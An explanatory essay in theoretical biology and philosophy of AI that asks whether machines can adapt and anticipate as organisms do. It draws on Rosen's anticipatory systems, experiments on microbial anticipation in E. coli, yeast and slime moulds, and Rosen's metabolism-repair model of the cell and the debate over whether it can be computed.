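# Can artificial systems adapt and anticipate as living organisms do?

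## What is claimed about adaptation, anticipation and complexity

People have long compared how living things cope with a changing world to how machines work. A tree sheds its leaves before the frost, and a child who has burned a finger keeps away from the stove. Computers also cope with change, much better than they did a few years ago. Theoretical biologists have long disagreed about whether the resemblance is only superficial, and one group of theorists holds that it is.

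The best-known version of their view is in *Anticipatory Systems* (2012), which the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen wrote in 1979 and first published in 1985. Mihai Nadin, of the University of Texas at Dallas, wrote in *Anticipation and the artificial* (2009) that anticipation is what distinguishes living things. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman have based a related argument on the way organisms find new uses for things.

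The strongest version of the claim is that organisms change themselves over time and act on what they expect to happen, while machines only react to present input, moving to their next state by rules that somebody gave them. On this view, faster chips and more memory will not close the gap, because organisms have a kind of complexity that machines lack.

In *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, Soto-Astorga and Letelier call a system reactive when its next state follows from its present state and a set of parameters. They classify language models, deep reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and generative networks as reactive, however sophisticated their behaviour. The claim combines self-change, anticipation and complexity, but a system could well have one without the others.

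### Adaptation

Adaptation is a change in a system that restores or improves its ability to cope with its surroundings. It can happen within a lifetime, as when skin tans, or over generations, as when a population of moths darkens because birds eat the pale ones. Adaptation within a lifetime has three grades.

The slightest form of adaptation is adjusting a quantity under fixed rules. The pupil of the eye narrows in bright light and widens in the dark, but the reflex that controls it doesn't change. A system can also change its own structure. Months of lifting weights thicken muscle fibres, and the same load then produces a different response. Lastly, a system can change what counts as success. A violinist whose injured hand ends her career may take up teaching and come to judge a good day by how her students play. Self-change, meaning a change that a system makes to its own structure or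 rules, covers the muscle and the violinist but not the pupil of the eye.

The boundary is less firm than these examples suggest. A learning program changes its own internal numbers, and therefore its later responses, but it does so under a fixed rule. Soto-Astorga and Letelier still count such programs as reactive. But muscle also grows by fixed chemistry, and on a strict enough reading nothing in nature changes its own rules. It is more useful to say in each case what changed and what did not.

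The defenders of the claim don't think that organisms change everything, either. Soto-Astorga and Letelier follow the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who distinguished an organism's structure, the parts and processes that can come and go, from its organisation, the processes that make it the kind of thing it is and must persist for as long as it lives. If that is right, staying organised is one standard of success that never changes during an organism's life, and the violinist revises her aims while remaining subject to this standard, which she did not choose.

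### Anticipation

To anticipate is to change what one does now because of what one expects later. Rosen defines an anticipatory system more narrowly, as one containing "a predictive model of itself and/or its environment" that lets it change state now in accord with predictions about a later moment (first edition of Rosen's book, quoted in Poli, 2009, *The Many Aspects of Anticipation*).

In *Predictive and Anticipatory Computing*, Nadin (2017) distinguishes anticipation from guesses, expectations, forecasts and predictions, because anticipation always shows itself in action. For example, a man who puts up his umbrella when he is caught in a shower is reacting. A woman who hears that it will rain but leaves her umbrella at home has a forecast and does not act on it. A person who expects rain and carries an umbrella while the street is still dry is anticipating, even though the rain may never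 fall. Chrisley's *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems* quotes a 1978 paper in which Rosen argues that the actual stimulus in such cases is the prediction, rather than the data that went into it.

This was Rosen's way round an old objection. Strictly speaking, he wrote, an anticipatory system is one whose present change depends on future circumstances, and scientists had refused to study such systems because causes do not run backwards. A predictive model removes the difficulty, since the model and its prediction both exist now. Chrisley sets out the usual formal version, which in words is:

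next state = F(present state, predicted next state)

Here F stands for whatever rule links them. Chrisley also points out that the prediction is part of the system, and so part of its present state. Anything that depends on the present state and the prediction therefore depends on the present state alone, and the equation reduces to the one that describes a reactive system. So the form of the equation cannot distinguish organisms from machines. The difference has to lie inside the system, in whether some part of it works as a model and controls the rest.

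Soto-Astorga and Letelier accept that burden and set four conditions:

- The system contains a partial model of something else.
- The model's present state stands for a future state of that thing, so the model must run faster than what it models.
- The system acts on the prediction.
- The model helps to preserve some property of the system, such as its organisation.

In their view, language models fail because they hold statistical summaries of past text and nothing that runs ahead of events in the world. Examining what goes on inside these models could confirm or refute this. They also argue, more broadly, that no computation can be tied to the dynamics of its environment in the required physical way, because the same computation can run on any material. This argument is less convincing, because a particular computer running a particular program has a definite speed, and weather services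 can compute tomorrow's weather before it happens.

Rosen thought that even molecules could show model-based behaviour, so a system needs no mind to anticipate. His daughter Judith Rosen, in her preface to the second edition, gives the example of plants sold as annuals in western New York. Many are perennials from places without a hard winter. Native plants begin to go dormant in August, while the imports flower until the first freeze kills them. Growers exploit the same weakness when they imitate the cues of spring to make Easter lilies bloom on time. She takes such errors as proof that the plants rely on models, which keep yielding predictions after conditions have changed. A sceptic could reply that a plant merely reacts to day length, and that its apparent foresight comes from natural selection. The example still shows that a response based entirely on the past can be well timed for the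 future.

*Not Everything We Know We Learned* places algorithms that predict the future from past experience within the reactive paradigm, a common complaint against machine learning. By the same test, plants that anticipate the seasons would be reactive too, because any information they carry about the seasons came from those their ancestors lived through.

The theorists also disagree about which systems can anticipate. Nadin holds that anticipation distinguishes living things from everything else. Poli reads Rosen as having shown that even non-living systems can anticipate, and adds that no algorithm can model the behaviour of any system that does. Poli therefore draws the line between systems that algorithms can model and those they cannot, and the argument depends on complexity.

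### Three meanings of "complexity"

Nadin (2013) complains that the word "complexity" has lost its meaning through indiscriminate use, and the debate about machines supports him. In the everyday sense, a complex system has many interacting parts, as a cell, a city and a large computer program all do. If the theorists meant only this, they would have no argument against machines, because engineers can keep adding parts.

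The two technical senses depend on what a step-by-step procedure can do. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of rules and as much memory as it needs. A result is computable if a Turing machine could obtain it. A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single Turing machine answers all of them correctly.

The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish on a given input. Whether it finishes within a thousand steps is computable, because we can run it for that many steps and check. Whether it ever finishes is harder to determine, because after a million steps without a result, nobody can tell just by watching whether it will finish in the next million.

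No program can read any program and its input and always report correctly whether that program will halt. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to build another program, called Contrary. Contrary would read a program's text and run the checker to find out whether that program would halt if it received its own text as input. If the checker reported that the program would halt, Contrary would loop forever. If the checker reported that it would run forever, Contrary would stop at once. Given its own text, Contrary would therefore loop if the checker reported that it halts, and halt if the checker reported that it loops. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. This argument goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

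Undecidability is a property of the whole class of questions. Many questions about individual programs are easy to settle, and every step that any program takes is mechanical.

Rosen calls a system complex when no computable model captures it completely. Partial models are still possible, since, as Poli notes, one can freeze such a system at some stage and compute that stage. Rosen argued from a mathematical model of the cell that organisms are complex in this sense, but his critics dispute the proof. In *Rethinking the Experiment*, Nadin (2016) introduces a different notion, G-complexity, to separate decidable from undecidable domains of knowledge, and he places living things on the undecidable side.

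These two senses have different consequences for machines. If an organism had no complete computable model, no computer could fully reproduce it. But undecidable questions about an organism's future would not rule out a full reproduction, because some questions about computer programs, such as whether they will halt, are also undecidable. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) deals only with computable systems, and concludes that those whose complexity keeps growing in a strong, open-ended way must be undecidable. On that result, a program of this kind would share undecidability with living organisms.

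### How current AI systems work

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are language models. Each is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The program repeats this an immense number of times. Further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that human raters or automatic checks approve.

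After training, developers normally leave the weights unchanged. The context, which is the text given to the model, varies from one use to the next. It includes instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The model produces a fragment of text, which is added to the context, and the process repeats.

Developers run the model as an agent by surrounding it with software, often called a harness. The harness carries out actions the model specifies, such as searching the web or running a program, and adds the results to the context. Such an agent can work for hours and change a good deal in the world without any of its weights changing.

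### Four questions, tried on a thermostat

Four narrow questions can be asked about such a system: what changes in it and what stays fixed, who set the standard of success, where the predictive model came from, and what the system itself loses if it fails. These are more useful than asking whether the system "really" adapts or anticipates, which tends to lead to a dispute about words.

A room thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 adjusts under fixed rules. The switch opens and closes and the room warms and cools, but the two temperatures and the rule connecting them to the switch stay the same. The householder set those temperatures with a dial, within limits the manufacturer chose. The thermostat has no predictive model, since it responds only to the current temperature. If the heating fails, the people in the house get cold, but the thermostat is unharmed.

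A better model changes only some of these answers. Engineers have long known that feedback acts late, after a disturbance has had its effect, and Poli describes the feed-forward controllers they developed for this reason. A hypothetical thermostat receives the weather forecast, has measured how slowly its house warms up, and lights the boiler at four in the morning because a freeze is forecast for six. It anticipates by the wording of Rosen's formula, because it contains a predictive model of its environment and changes state now in accord with a prediction about a later time. The model came partly from the manufacturer and partly from records of earlier nights, and one number in it, the rate at which the house warms, changes with experience. But the householder still sets the standard of success, and the thermostat still has nothing at stake.

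Soto-Astorga and Letelier would exclude the thermostat on the ground that it cannot make mistakes of its own. They argue that an error presupposes a norm inside the system. For an organism, that norm is its own continued organisation. A reactive system has no such norm, so the cold bedroom is a mistake only to the people in it. This is a serious difference between a thermostat and a tree, but it concerns whose purposes the prediction serves. The thermostat still made a prediction and acted on it when it lit the boiler at four, so the argument does not show that machines cannot do this.

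## Microbes that prepare for what has not yet happened

Some bacteria, amoebas and slime moulds begin to change before the conditions that require the change arrive, even though they have no brain or nerves. Microbes are a better comparison for machines than dogs or people are, because biologists can often trace what happens inside them molecule by molecule. However, much of what microbes do is only adjustment under fixed rules.

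### How a bacterium gets used to its surroundings

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut of mammals, swims in straight runs. Now and then it tumbles and heads in a new, random direction. It finds food by tumbling less often while conditions are improving. Biologists call this chemotaxis. Receptors on the cell's surface control a signalling enzyme, and the more active this enzyme is, the more the cell tumbles. When food molecules bind to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active and the cell swims straight for longer.

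If the activity stayed low for as long as there was food about, a cell in a rich patch could not tell whether it was heading for a richer one. Small chemical tags called methyl groups solve this problem. As *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* explains, an enzyme called CheR adds tags mostly to inactive receptors, which makes them more active. A second enzyme, CheB, removes tags mostly from active receptors, which quiets them. Either way, the activity moves back towards its resting level. In the simplest model:

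dm/dt = k(a0 − a)

Here m is the average number of methyl groups on a receptor, dm/dt is the rate at which m changes, a is the current activity on a scale from 0 to 1, a0 is the resting activity, and k sets the speed.

The equation follows from what the two enzymes do. In the model used in *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate*, CheR works at a rate proportional to the inactive share of receptors, 1 − a, and CheB at a rate proportional to the active share, a. In a normal cell, CheB's full rate is twice CheR's. If r is CheR's full rate, then dm/dt = r(1 − a) − 2ra = 3r(1/3 − a). So k is 3r and the resting activity is one third. This is the activity at which the two enzymes balance, and no part of the cell stores it as a number.

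Suppose, for example, that k is 0.1 per second and that each extra methyl group raises the activity by 0.5 (both numbers are invented). When food arrives, the activity drops from 0.33 to 0.13. The gap is 0.20, so m starts to rise at 0.02 groups per second. As m rises, the activity recovers, the gap narrows and the rise slows down. The gap halves about every 14 seconds, so the activity is 0.23 after 14 seconds, 0.28 after 28 and 0.32 after a minute. It eventually returns to 0.33 although the food is still there, and the average receptor then carries 0.4 more methyl groups than before.

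Changing k would alter how long the recovery takes but not where it ends, because m keeps changing until a equals a0. Engineers call this integral feedback, since m adds up the past gaps between the actual and the resting activity. A simple cruise control follows the same equation, with the throttle in place of m and speed in place of activity. When the car slows on a hill, the throttle keeps opening while the car is below the set speed, and the car returns to that speed with the throttle wider open than before. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that a leading model of chemotaxis has integral feedback built into its structure. They argued that some form of it is necessary for activity to return exactly to baseline whatever the quantities of the enzymes.

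Adaptation in real cells is less exact. An exact return requires the rate of methylation to depend only on activity, but *Tethered particle motion of the adaptation enzyme CheR in bacterial chemotaxis* describes bacteria with a single type of receptor in which methylation slows sharply as the tags accumulate. Still, the process is similar enough to cruise control to show that this grade of adaptation doesn't separate organisms from machines. The number of tags changes under a fixed rule. The driver chooses the speed, whereas natural selection set the balance of the enzymes, but neither system needs a model of what is coming.

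### Preparation that a lineage has acquired

The simplest anticipating microbes have an internal clock. Cyanobacteria live by photosynthesis, which releases oxygen, and some also capture nitrogen from the air with an enzyme that oxygen inhibits. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes how single cells photosynthesise by day and step up the nitrogen enzyme just before dark, following an inherited daily rhythm. Soto-Astorga and Letelier require a predictive model to run faster than the thing it models, but this clock runs at the same speed as the day. Their condition looks too strict, because a watch set ten minutes ahead shows a future time while running at normal speed.

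At least one species of cyanobacteria can also prepare for seasons. Experiments published in 2024 showed that it uses day length as a cue and readies itself for cold when the days are short. *Could photoperiodic responses have evolved before the emergence of circadian clocks?* cautions that biologists have studied this in only one bacterial species and don't yet know the mechanism. The cell may not need a clock, because it could measure the day with something like an hourglass, in which dawn starts a process and some substance builds up until dusk. Its whole "model" of winter would then be the amount of that substance and an inherited response to it, which is similar to what a sceptic might say about Judith Rosen's plants.

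Other events happen at no fixed time but follow a reliable sign. When a mammal swallows an *E. coli* cell, the cell first warms up in the mouth and then loses oxygen on its way into the gut. Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008), in *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, asked whether the bacterium responds to warmth as though oxygen were already falling. They grew cells in vessels where they could control temperature and oxygen separately, and measured gene activity across the genome. When they warmed the cells from 25 to 37 degrees, the cells turned down the genes for using oxygen, even though oxygen was still plentiful.

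Across all the genes, the responses to warming and oxygen loss had a moderate correlation of 0.39, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. This doesn't seem to come from a general stress response that any shock would trigger, because the response to oxygen loss had a correlation of only −0.06 with the response to ultraviolet light and 0.11 with the response to osmotic stress, which salt can cause.

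The two responses might still share some chemistry that cells could not separate. To test this, the researchers bred the bacteria under reversed conditions, with oxygen rising 40 minutes after each warming and falling 40 minutes after each cooling. They varied the phase lengths so that the cells could not adapt to a fixed cycle. In fewer than a hundred generations, the bacteria were growing over 50 per cent faster in the warm, oxygen-rich phase. The correlation measured 44 minutes after warming had dropped from 0.39 to 0.06.

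So the link is not chemically necessary. It is less certain that the gut produced it, and Tagkopoulos and colleagues concede that some other pattern in the wild could have done so. The link also works in both directions, since a loss of oxygen switched on genes that protect against heat. On the way into the gut, warmth comes before the loss of oxygen, so this response can hardly be a forecast. It looks more like an association between conditions that occur together.

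In the same paper, the researchers also evolved anticipation in a computer simulation. The cells had genes, RNA and proteins that mutated at random, and cells that gathered more energy multiplied. In one simulated world, food arrived shortly after either of two signals, but not after both at once. No stable solution appeared for the first 1,100 epochs, each a fixed stretch of simulated time. Eventually a gene duplicated, the copy took on a new role, and a lineage emerged that produced its food-gathering protein at the right moment.

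A signal caused the cell to make a protein that started production of the food-gathering protein in an unfinished form and also blocked the finishing step. When the signal ended, the first protein decayed quickly, which removed the block, and the finished food-gathering protein appeared just as the food did. When both signals came together, each caused the other's protein to be inactivated, and the cell stayed idle.

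The simulation ran entirely on ordinary computers, so a computable process can produce something that fits the wording of Rosen's definition. The simulation is closer to a machine than to a bacterium in terms of who set the standard, because the researchers decided what counted as food. A simulated cell could lose only its place in a table of numbers.

### Lactose before maltose

A link that works in only one direction would be better evidence of prediction. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found one in *E. coli*, which encounters lactose before maltose in the gut. Lactose switches on genes for digesting both sugars, while maltose switches on only the genes for digesting maltose.

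A connection between two sugars could be an accident of evolution. To rule this out, Mitchell (2009) set three tests in *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning*, the doctoral thesis behind the paper. First, exposure to the early condition must help the organism with the later one, but not the other way around. Second, unrelated cues must not have the same effect. Third, preparing must put the organism at a disadvantage while the first condition lasts, so that only the later benefit can explain why the response has survived.

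The bacteria passed all three tests. Exposure to lactose helped cells grow better on maltose, but exposure to maltose didn't help them grow on lactose, and other sugars didn't prepare them for maltose. To test whether the response was a disadvantage when no maltose followed, Mitchell examined strains that another researcher had grown on lactose without maltose afterward. After several months, according to Weizmann USA's *Exploring the Physical World*, these strains had evolved to stop activating their maltose genes when exposed to lactose.

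Baker's yeast gave similar results when exposed to the stresses of winemaking. Yeast produces alcohol as it ferments sugar. When the sugar runs out, it burns the alcohol instead, which exposes it to damaging forms of oxygen. More cells survived when Mitchell applied the stresses in their natural order than when he reversed them. The earlier stress had switched on genes that the cells would need for the later one.

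Preparing early benefits a cell only if the sign is reliable enough. Suppose that making the maltose enzymes early always reduces a cell's growth by 2 units, but having them ready adds 10 units if maltose arrives. Making them early then increases growth on average when maltose follows lactose more than one time in five. Mitchell built a fuller mathematical model of this trade-off and checked its predictions on *E. coli*.

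He tried to create a new link but failed. Every day for three months, he exposed cultures of *E. coli* to one condition and then to another unconnected with it in nature, for instance maltose followed by a burst of heat. The bacteria never evolved to prepare for the heat when they met the maltose. Some became more resistant to heat all the time, which is a simpler solution. At least over months, selection seems to remove a link like this more easily than it builds one.

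Few experiments of this kind exist. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* looked for anticipation with seven carbon sources and counted only two earlier reports of it in *E. coli*. There are some cases in other microbes. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes yeast that, when its preferred nutrient is low or falling, starts preparing for it to run out. In *Candida albicans*, a fungus that infects people, *Glucose-enhanced oxidative stress resistance* identifies glucose as the cue for a defence against oxidative damage.

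### Expectations formed within one life

In the stage of its life that biologists usually study, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it crawls in search of bacteria and yeasts to eat. In *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008) let pieces of it crawl along narrow lanes in warm, damp air. They made the air cooler and drier in three ten-minute pulses, typically an hour apart, and the slime mould slowed down during each one. They then kept the air warm and damp, but many of the slime moulds slowed down again when the fourth pulse would have come.

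The average speed of 43 slime moulds dropped at that moment, and the researchers compared them with 39 controls that had received no earlier pulses. In a larger count of 121 trials with hourly pulses, 40 per cent showed no slowdown at the right time, 30 per cent showed one, 20 per cent two and 10 per cent three. Intervals from 30 to 90 minutes gave broadly similar results. Several hours later, when the rhythm had faded, a single pulse could bring it back in slime moulds trained with hourly pulses, but not in those trained at 40 or 80 minutes.

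Saigusa and colleagues suggest a mechanism that needs no nerves. Many chemical processes in the slime mould rise and fall, each with its own period. At first they are out of step, so their effects on speed cancel out. Regular pulses bring the processes with a matching period into step. These stay in step for a while after the pulses stop, so the slime mould slows when the next pulse would have come. The rhythm then fades because the periods are not quite equal. For example, two oscillators with periods of 60 and 66 minutes that start in step will be exactly opposed after five and a half hours, when the first has completed 5.5 cycles and the second 5.

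The slime mould probably didn't evolve to expect this particular rhythm, since changes that recur every 30 to 90 minutes are uncommon in nature. Selection may have given it a collection of oscillators, but the laboratory pulses set the rhythm. Under the proposed mechanism, though, even this is a change of state rather than self-change, because the oscillators keep the same periods and only their timing relative to one another changes.

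It is also unclear whether this is a prediction. A child's swing keeps its rhythm after the last push without predicting another. The difference, if there is one, is that the slime mould's oscillations control a response it normally makes to bad conditions. It is unknown whether slowing down early helps the slime mould, and there is no equivalent here of Mitchell's growth tests.

Nobody had systematically tried such an experiment on another single-celled species until Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller and faster amoeba in *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*. They gave each of 21 cells four flashes of blue light, with 60 to 100 seconds of darkness in between. The light slows the flow of fluid inside the cell. When the fifth flash was due and did not come, the median speed of the flow fell from about 23 to 16 micrometres per second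 and then recovered. The researchers counted a drop of more than 20 per cent as anticipation, and 19 of the 21 cells met that criterion.

The criterion is generous. Their table shows drops of that size in 5 cells during the first stretch of recording, before any flash, and in 8 during the second. The 19 cells that met the criterion at the first missing flash still stand out from ordinary fluctuation, but at the second missing flash the number was back to 8. The researchers also knew which stretches of film they were measuring, which is a real weakness because the result depends on marking moving specks by hand. Mueller and colleagues warn that learning in single cells can be very specific to a species, which makes replication difficult.

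Simpler learning in single cells has had more attention. For example, in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*, Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) modelled how the slime mould gets used to a repeated stimulus. Habituation is adaptation within one lifetime, but it doesn't require the slime mould to expect anything at a particular time.

### What a trained network has in common with a bacterium

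Both *E. coli* teams borrowed terms from animal psychology. Tagkopoulos and colleagues wrote of associative learning, and Mitchell wrote of conditioning, as in the dogs that Ivan Pavlov trained to salivate at a bell. Yitzhak Pilpel, who supervised Mitchell's thesis, told Weizmann USA that "evolution over many generations replaces conditioned learning, but the end result is similar."

The bacteria's anticipation resembles that of Pavlov's dogs only while the environment stays the same. When Pavlov stopped feeding his dogs after the bell, the same dogs stopped salivating, but when maltose stopped following lactose, the bacterial population changed because mutants that wasted less took over. A cell without the mutation would keep making useless enzymes however often the maltose failed to arrive. The anticipation had evolved over generations, and each cell simply inherited it. The thermostat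 that measures how slowly its house warms up learns more from its own experience than such a cell does.

Selection shaped the regulatory network of *E. coli* over many generations, as training shapes a neural network's weights over many examples. Both systems then run on what they inherited. A common complaint about neural networks is that their training is over before anyone uses them. This is often true, but anyone who accepts that the bacterium anticipates maltose cannot exclude a trained network merely because its model came from an earlier process. The slime mould is a better example for critics of machines because it can pick up a new pattern itself, although a network with fixed weights can also do this from its input.

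One difference in origin is that developers choose what a network's training rewards. Bacteria evolved to digest maltose without anyone choosing that goal, only because cells that did it well left more descendants.

Defenders of the distinction can also reply that a cell builds the receptors, enzymes and genes that make up its model, replaces them as they wear out, and fuels this work with food that the model helps it obtain. If it prepares badly for long enough, it may lose the means to prepare at all. A network's weights, by contrast, are stored on hardware that people manufacture, power and repair, and a bad prediction does the network no damage. Some theorists go further and argue that a system can have standards of its own only if its existence is precarious in the way a cell's is.

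The reply is factually correct, and the difference in what the system itself stands to lose is large. But a cell does not improve its model by maintaining it. The bacteria that lived on lactose alone kept building and repairing the machinery to prepare for a change that no longer came. They grew more slowly as a result, until mutants that did not make this preparation replaced them.

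## Rosen's model of the cell and the claim that it cannot be computed

The bacterium that prepares for maltose also makes the enzymes it uses to prepare. Those enzymes wear out, and the cell replaces them using other enzymes, which also wear out. In 1958, Robert Rosen began publishing on how a system can replace all its own working parts without an endless series of makers, each needed to replace the one before. His solution was a small mathematical model of the cell. In *Life Itself* (1991), he used it to argue that no computer program can fully model an organism.

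### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen treated an enzyme as a mathematical function, a rule that turns each input into one output. Glucokinase, for example, turns glucose and ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, into glucose 6-phosphate and ADP. All of a cell's reactions together make up one enormous function, the cell's metabolism:

f: A → B, with f(a) = b

Here A is the set of all mixtures of raw materials the cell might take in, and B is the set of all mixtures of products it might make. The function f turns the actual mixture of raw materials, a, into the actual mixture of products, b.

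Since f stands for the enzymes, something has to replace it as they wear out. Rosen added a second function, which he called repair:

Φ: B → H(A,B), with Φ(b) = f

H(A,B) is the set of metabolisms the cell could have, each a function from A to B. Φ builds the metabolism from the products, as a cell builds enzymes from amino acids. Letelier, Soto-Andrade and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational invariance and metabolic closure*, prefer to call this step replacement, because the cell makes a new enzyme rather than repairing the old one.

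Whatever carries out Φ wears out too, so Rosen needed a third function, which he called replication:

β: H(A,B) → H(B,H(A,B)), with β(f) = Φ

The set H(B,H(A,B)) contains the repair functions the cell could have, and β (beta) supplies the right one for the metabolism f. Rosen's name for this step, "replication", is misleading because the step doesn't involve copying DNA or dividing the cell.

Something must also produce β. A fourth function could do so, but a fifth would then have to produce the fourth. Rosen avoided this regress by arguing that b, which the cell already makes, can act as β.

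Suppose we give the products b to every repair function the cell could have. Each one returns a metabolism. Mathematicians call this operation, which takes each repair function to the metabolism it returns, evaluation at b. If no two repair functions return the same metabolism, the operation is invertible, which means that we can work back from a metabolism to the repair function that produced it. β has to produce Φ from f, and working back from f does this. So β is the inverse of evaluation at b, and once b exists, β needs no separate maker.

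Rosen described the result in Aristotle's terms. The material cause of a loaf is the dough, and its efficient cause is the baker. In the model, the food a is the material cause of b, and f is the efficient cause. The efficient cause of f is Φ, the efficient cause of Φ is β, and β comes with b, which f makes. The efficient causes therefore form a loop, which *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) writes as f → β → Φ → f. Rosen calls such a system closed to efficient causation, because everything that drives its processes comes from within. It is still open to matter, since it needs food.

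### A small example

Rosen never gave an example of such a system, not even a mathematical one. The following invented example uses arithmetic modulo 5, which replaces each result with its remainder after division by 5, so the only numbers are 0 to 4. For instance, 4 × 2 is 8, which becomes 3.

Let A and B both be this set of five numbers, and let the only possible metabolisms be rules of the form "multiply by k". If f is "multiply by 4" and the food a is 2, then the product b is 3.

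Suppose the only possible repair functions take y and return the metabolism "multiply by m times y", where m is a fixed number. Φ must return f, which is "multiply by 4", when given 3, so 3m must count as 4. Only m = 3 works, because 9 counts as 4, so Φ(y) is "multiply by 3y".

To find β, we reverse evaluation at 3, which turns each m into the metabolism "multiply by 3m". Multiplying by 2 undoes multiplying by 3, because 2 × 3 is 6, which counts as 1. So β turns the metabolism "multiply by k" into the repair function "multiply by 2ky". For k = 4, 2k is 8, which counts as 3, so the repair function is "multiply by 3y". This is Φ, so β recovers Φ from the metabolism that Φ produced.

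This example can be checked by hand, so Rosen's diagram has computable instances. But a computer that runs the example doesn't make any of its own parts. The rules of arithmetic also come from outside the loop, and without them the number 3 would not determine β. A defender of Rosen could reply that a cell doesn't make the laws of chemistry either.

The example works because it allows few functions. There are 3,125 possible functions from five numbers to five numbers. If any of them could be a metabolism, and any function from B to these metabolisms could be a repair function, about 95 trillion repair functions would return f when given 3, and nobody could work back from f to Φ. Rosen often wrote as though every function were allowed, but Letelier and colleagues showed that the model fails unless the sets of allowed functions are much smaller.

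In their own example, which uses arithmetic modulo 12, the number of matching repair functions depends on the numbers chosen. Food 5 has exactly one with the metabolism "multiply by 7" and two with "multiply by 2", while food 4 with "multiply by 5" has none.

Letelier and colleagues also tried a chemical example. Three substances, s, t and u, combine in three reactions to form st, su and stu, and each reaction needs one of these products as its catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. There are 27 ways to assign the catalysts. They excluded those in which a reaction's own ingredient or product catalyses it, and one in which stu catalyses nothing. In each of the three remaining assignments, the network makes all its own catalysts but still fails Rosen's mathematical condition that evaluation be invertible, because the reactions alone don't determine which of the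 three is the actual one.

### Rosen's argument against computable models

Rosen calls a system simple if a computer could simulate every model of it, and complex otherwise. He counts machines as simple and organisms as complex. In *Complex Systems*, Louie and Poli (2017) compare this difference to the one between finite and infinite sets, because no amount of adding to a finite set makes it infinite.

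The argument depends on whether a system's functions can be separated. An aeroplane's engines provide thrust and its wings provide lift, so an engineer can study them one at a time. A bird's wing provides both, and dissecting it cannot separate the two functions. Rosen held that all the functions of a simple system can be separated, and he called such functions "fractionable".

*A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) summarises Rosen's argument. Suppose a program modelled the closed loop. Its elements would be fractionable, so an item with two roles, such as f, which makes b and is acted on by β, would need a separate element for each role. Each new element would need a maker inside the program, and that maker would need another, leading to the regress that the loop was supposed to prevent. The program would therefore never finish. Rosen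 counted a function as simulable only if a Turing machine halts with the right answer after a finite number of steps, so he concluded that no program could model the loop.

The mathematician A. H. Louie, who has continued Rosen's work, puts the argument in terms of impredicativity. A definition is impredicative if it refers to a whole that includes the thing defined. For example, "the tallest player in the team" defines a player by referring to a team that includes that player. In Rosen's loop, each function depends on the others and so, indirectly, on itself. Louie and Poli state as a theorem that a natural system is complex if and only if it contains a closed path of efficient causation, and they treat both properties as equivalent to impredicativity.

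Two of their remarks weaken this. They call the question of what a Turing machine can compute incidental, because their proofs use only the finite length of a program. But a finite program can loop forever, so finite length does not rule out circular processes. They also write that a rock, usually a simple system, becomes complex for a geologist who can interact with it in many ways. By their theorem, the rock would then contain a closed path of efficient causation. But interacting with a rock cannot make it produce its own parts, and if complexity depends on the observer, it is hard to see how it could also be a difference in kind between organisms and machines.

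### From closure to anticipation

Louie and Poli hold that every living system anticipates and that every anticipatory system is impredicative. They connect closure with anticipation through Aristotle's final cause, the purpose for which something exists. In a closed loop of causes, unlike a one-way chain, we can explain a part by what it leads to as well as by what came before it, since f makes the products from which the cell rebuilds f. Because a purpose lies in the future, they regard anticipation as the scientific counterpart of a final cause.

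However, a part can have useful effects later without anything predicting them. Nothing in Rosen's diagram represents events before they happen, and the diagram doesn't include time. The bacteria that stopped preparing for maltose show that a cell can lose an anticipatory response and remain just as closed, because they still made their own enzymes.

The thermostat that lights the boiler because of a forecast is also a problem for the argument. It fits the wording of Rosen's definition of an anticipatory system but has no closure. If closure is necessary for anticipation, the definition needs a further condition to exclude the thermostat.

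Closure also has less to do with adaptation than one might expect, because Rosen designed the model to explain how a cell stays the same while its molecules come and go. The system in the arithmetic example can still change, however. Suppose the food is 1 for a single round. The product is then 4, and Φ(4) is "multiply by 12", which counts as "multiply by 2". When the food goes back to 2, the new metabolism again makes 4, and Φ again returns "multiply by 2". One round of different food has permanently changed the metabolism, so even a very small computable system can change itself. But the new metabolism is neither better nor worse than the old one, because the equations include no standard for coping well.

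### The dispute over the proof

Landauer and Bellman declared Rosen's approach false in 2002. According to Letelier and colleagues, the two suggested that the inversion Rosen needs is impossible, even formally. Apart from trivial cases, it is impossible when the model allows every function, but the arithmetic examples show that it can be possible when the functions are restricted. The objection therefore applies to the model as Rosen stated it, but not to the corrected version.

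Chu and Ho argued in 2006 that Rosen's account of machines contradicts itself. Rosen assumed that each function of a machine is carried out by an identifiable part, as the brakes stop a car. He also assumed that one can describe any machine completely by its possible states. Chu and Ho argued that these assumptions cannot both be true of Rosen's simplest example of a machine.

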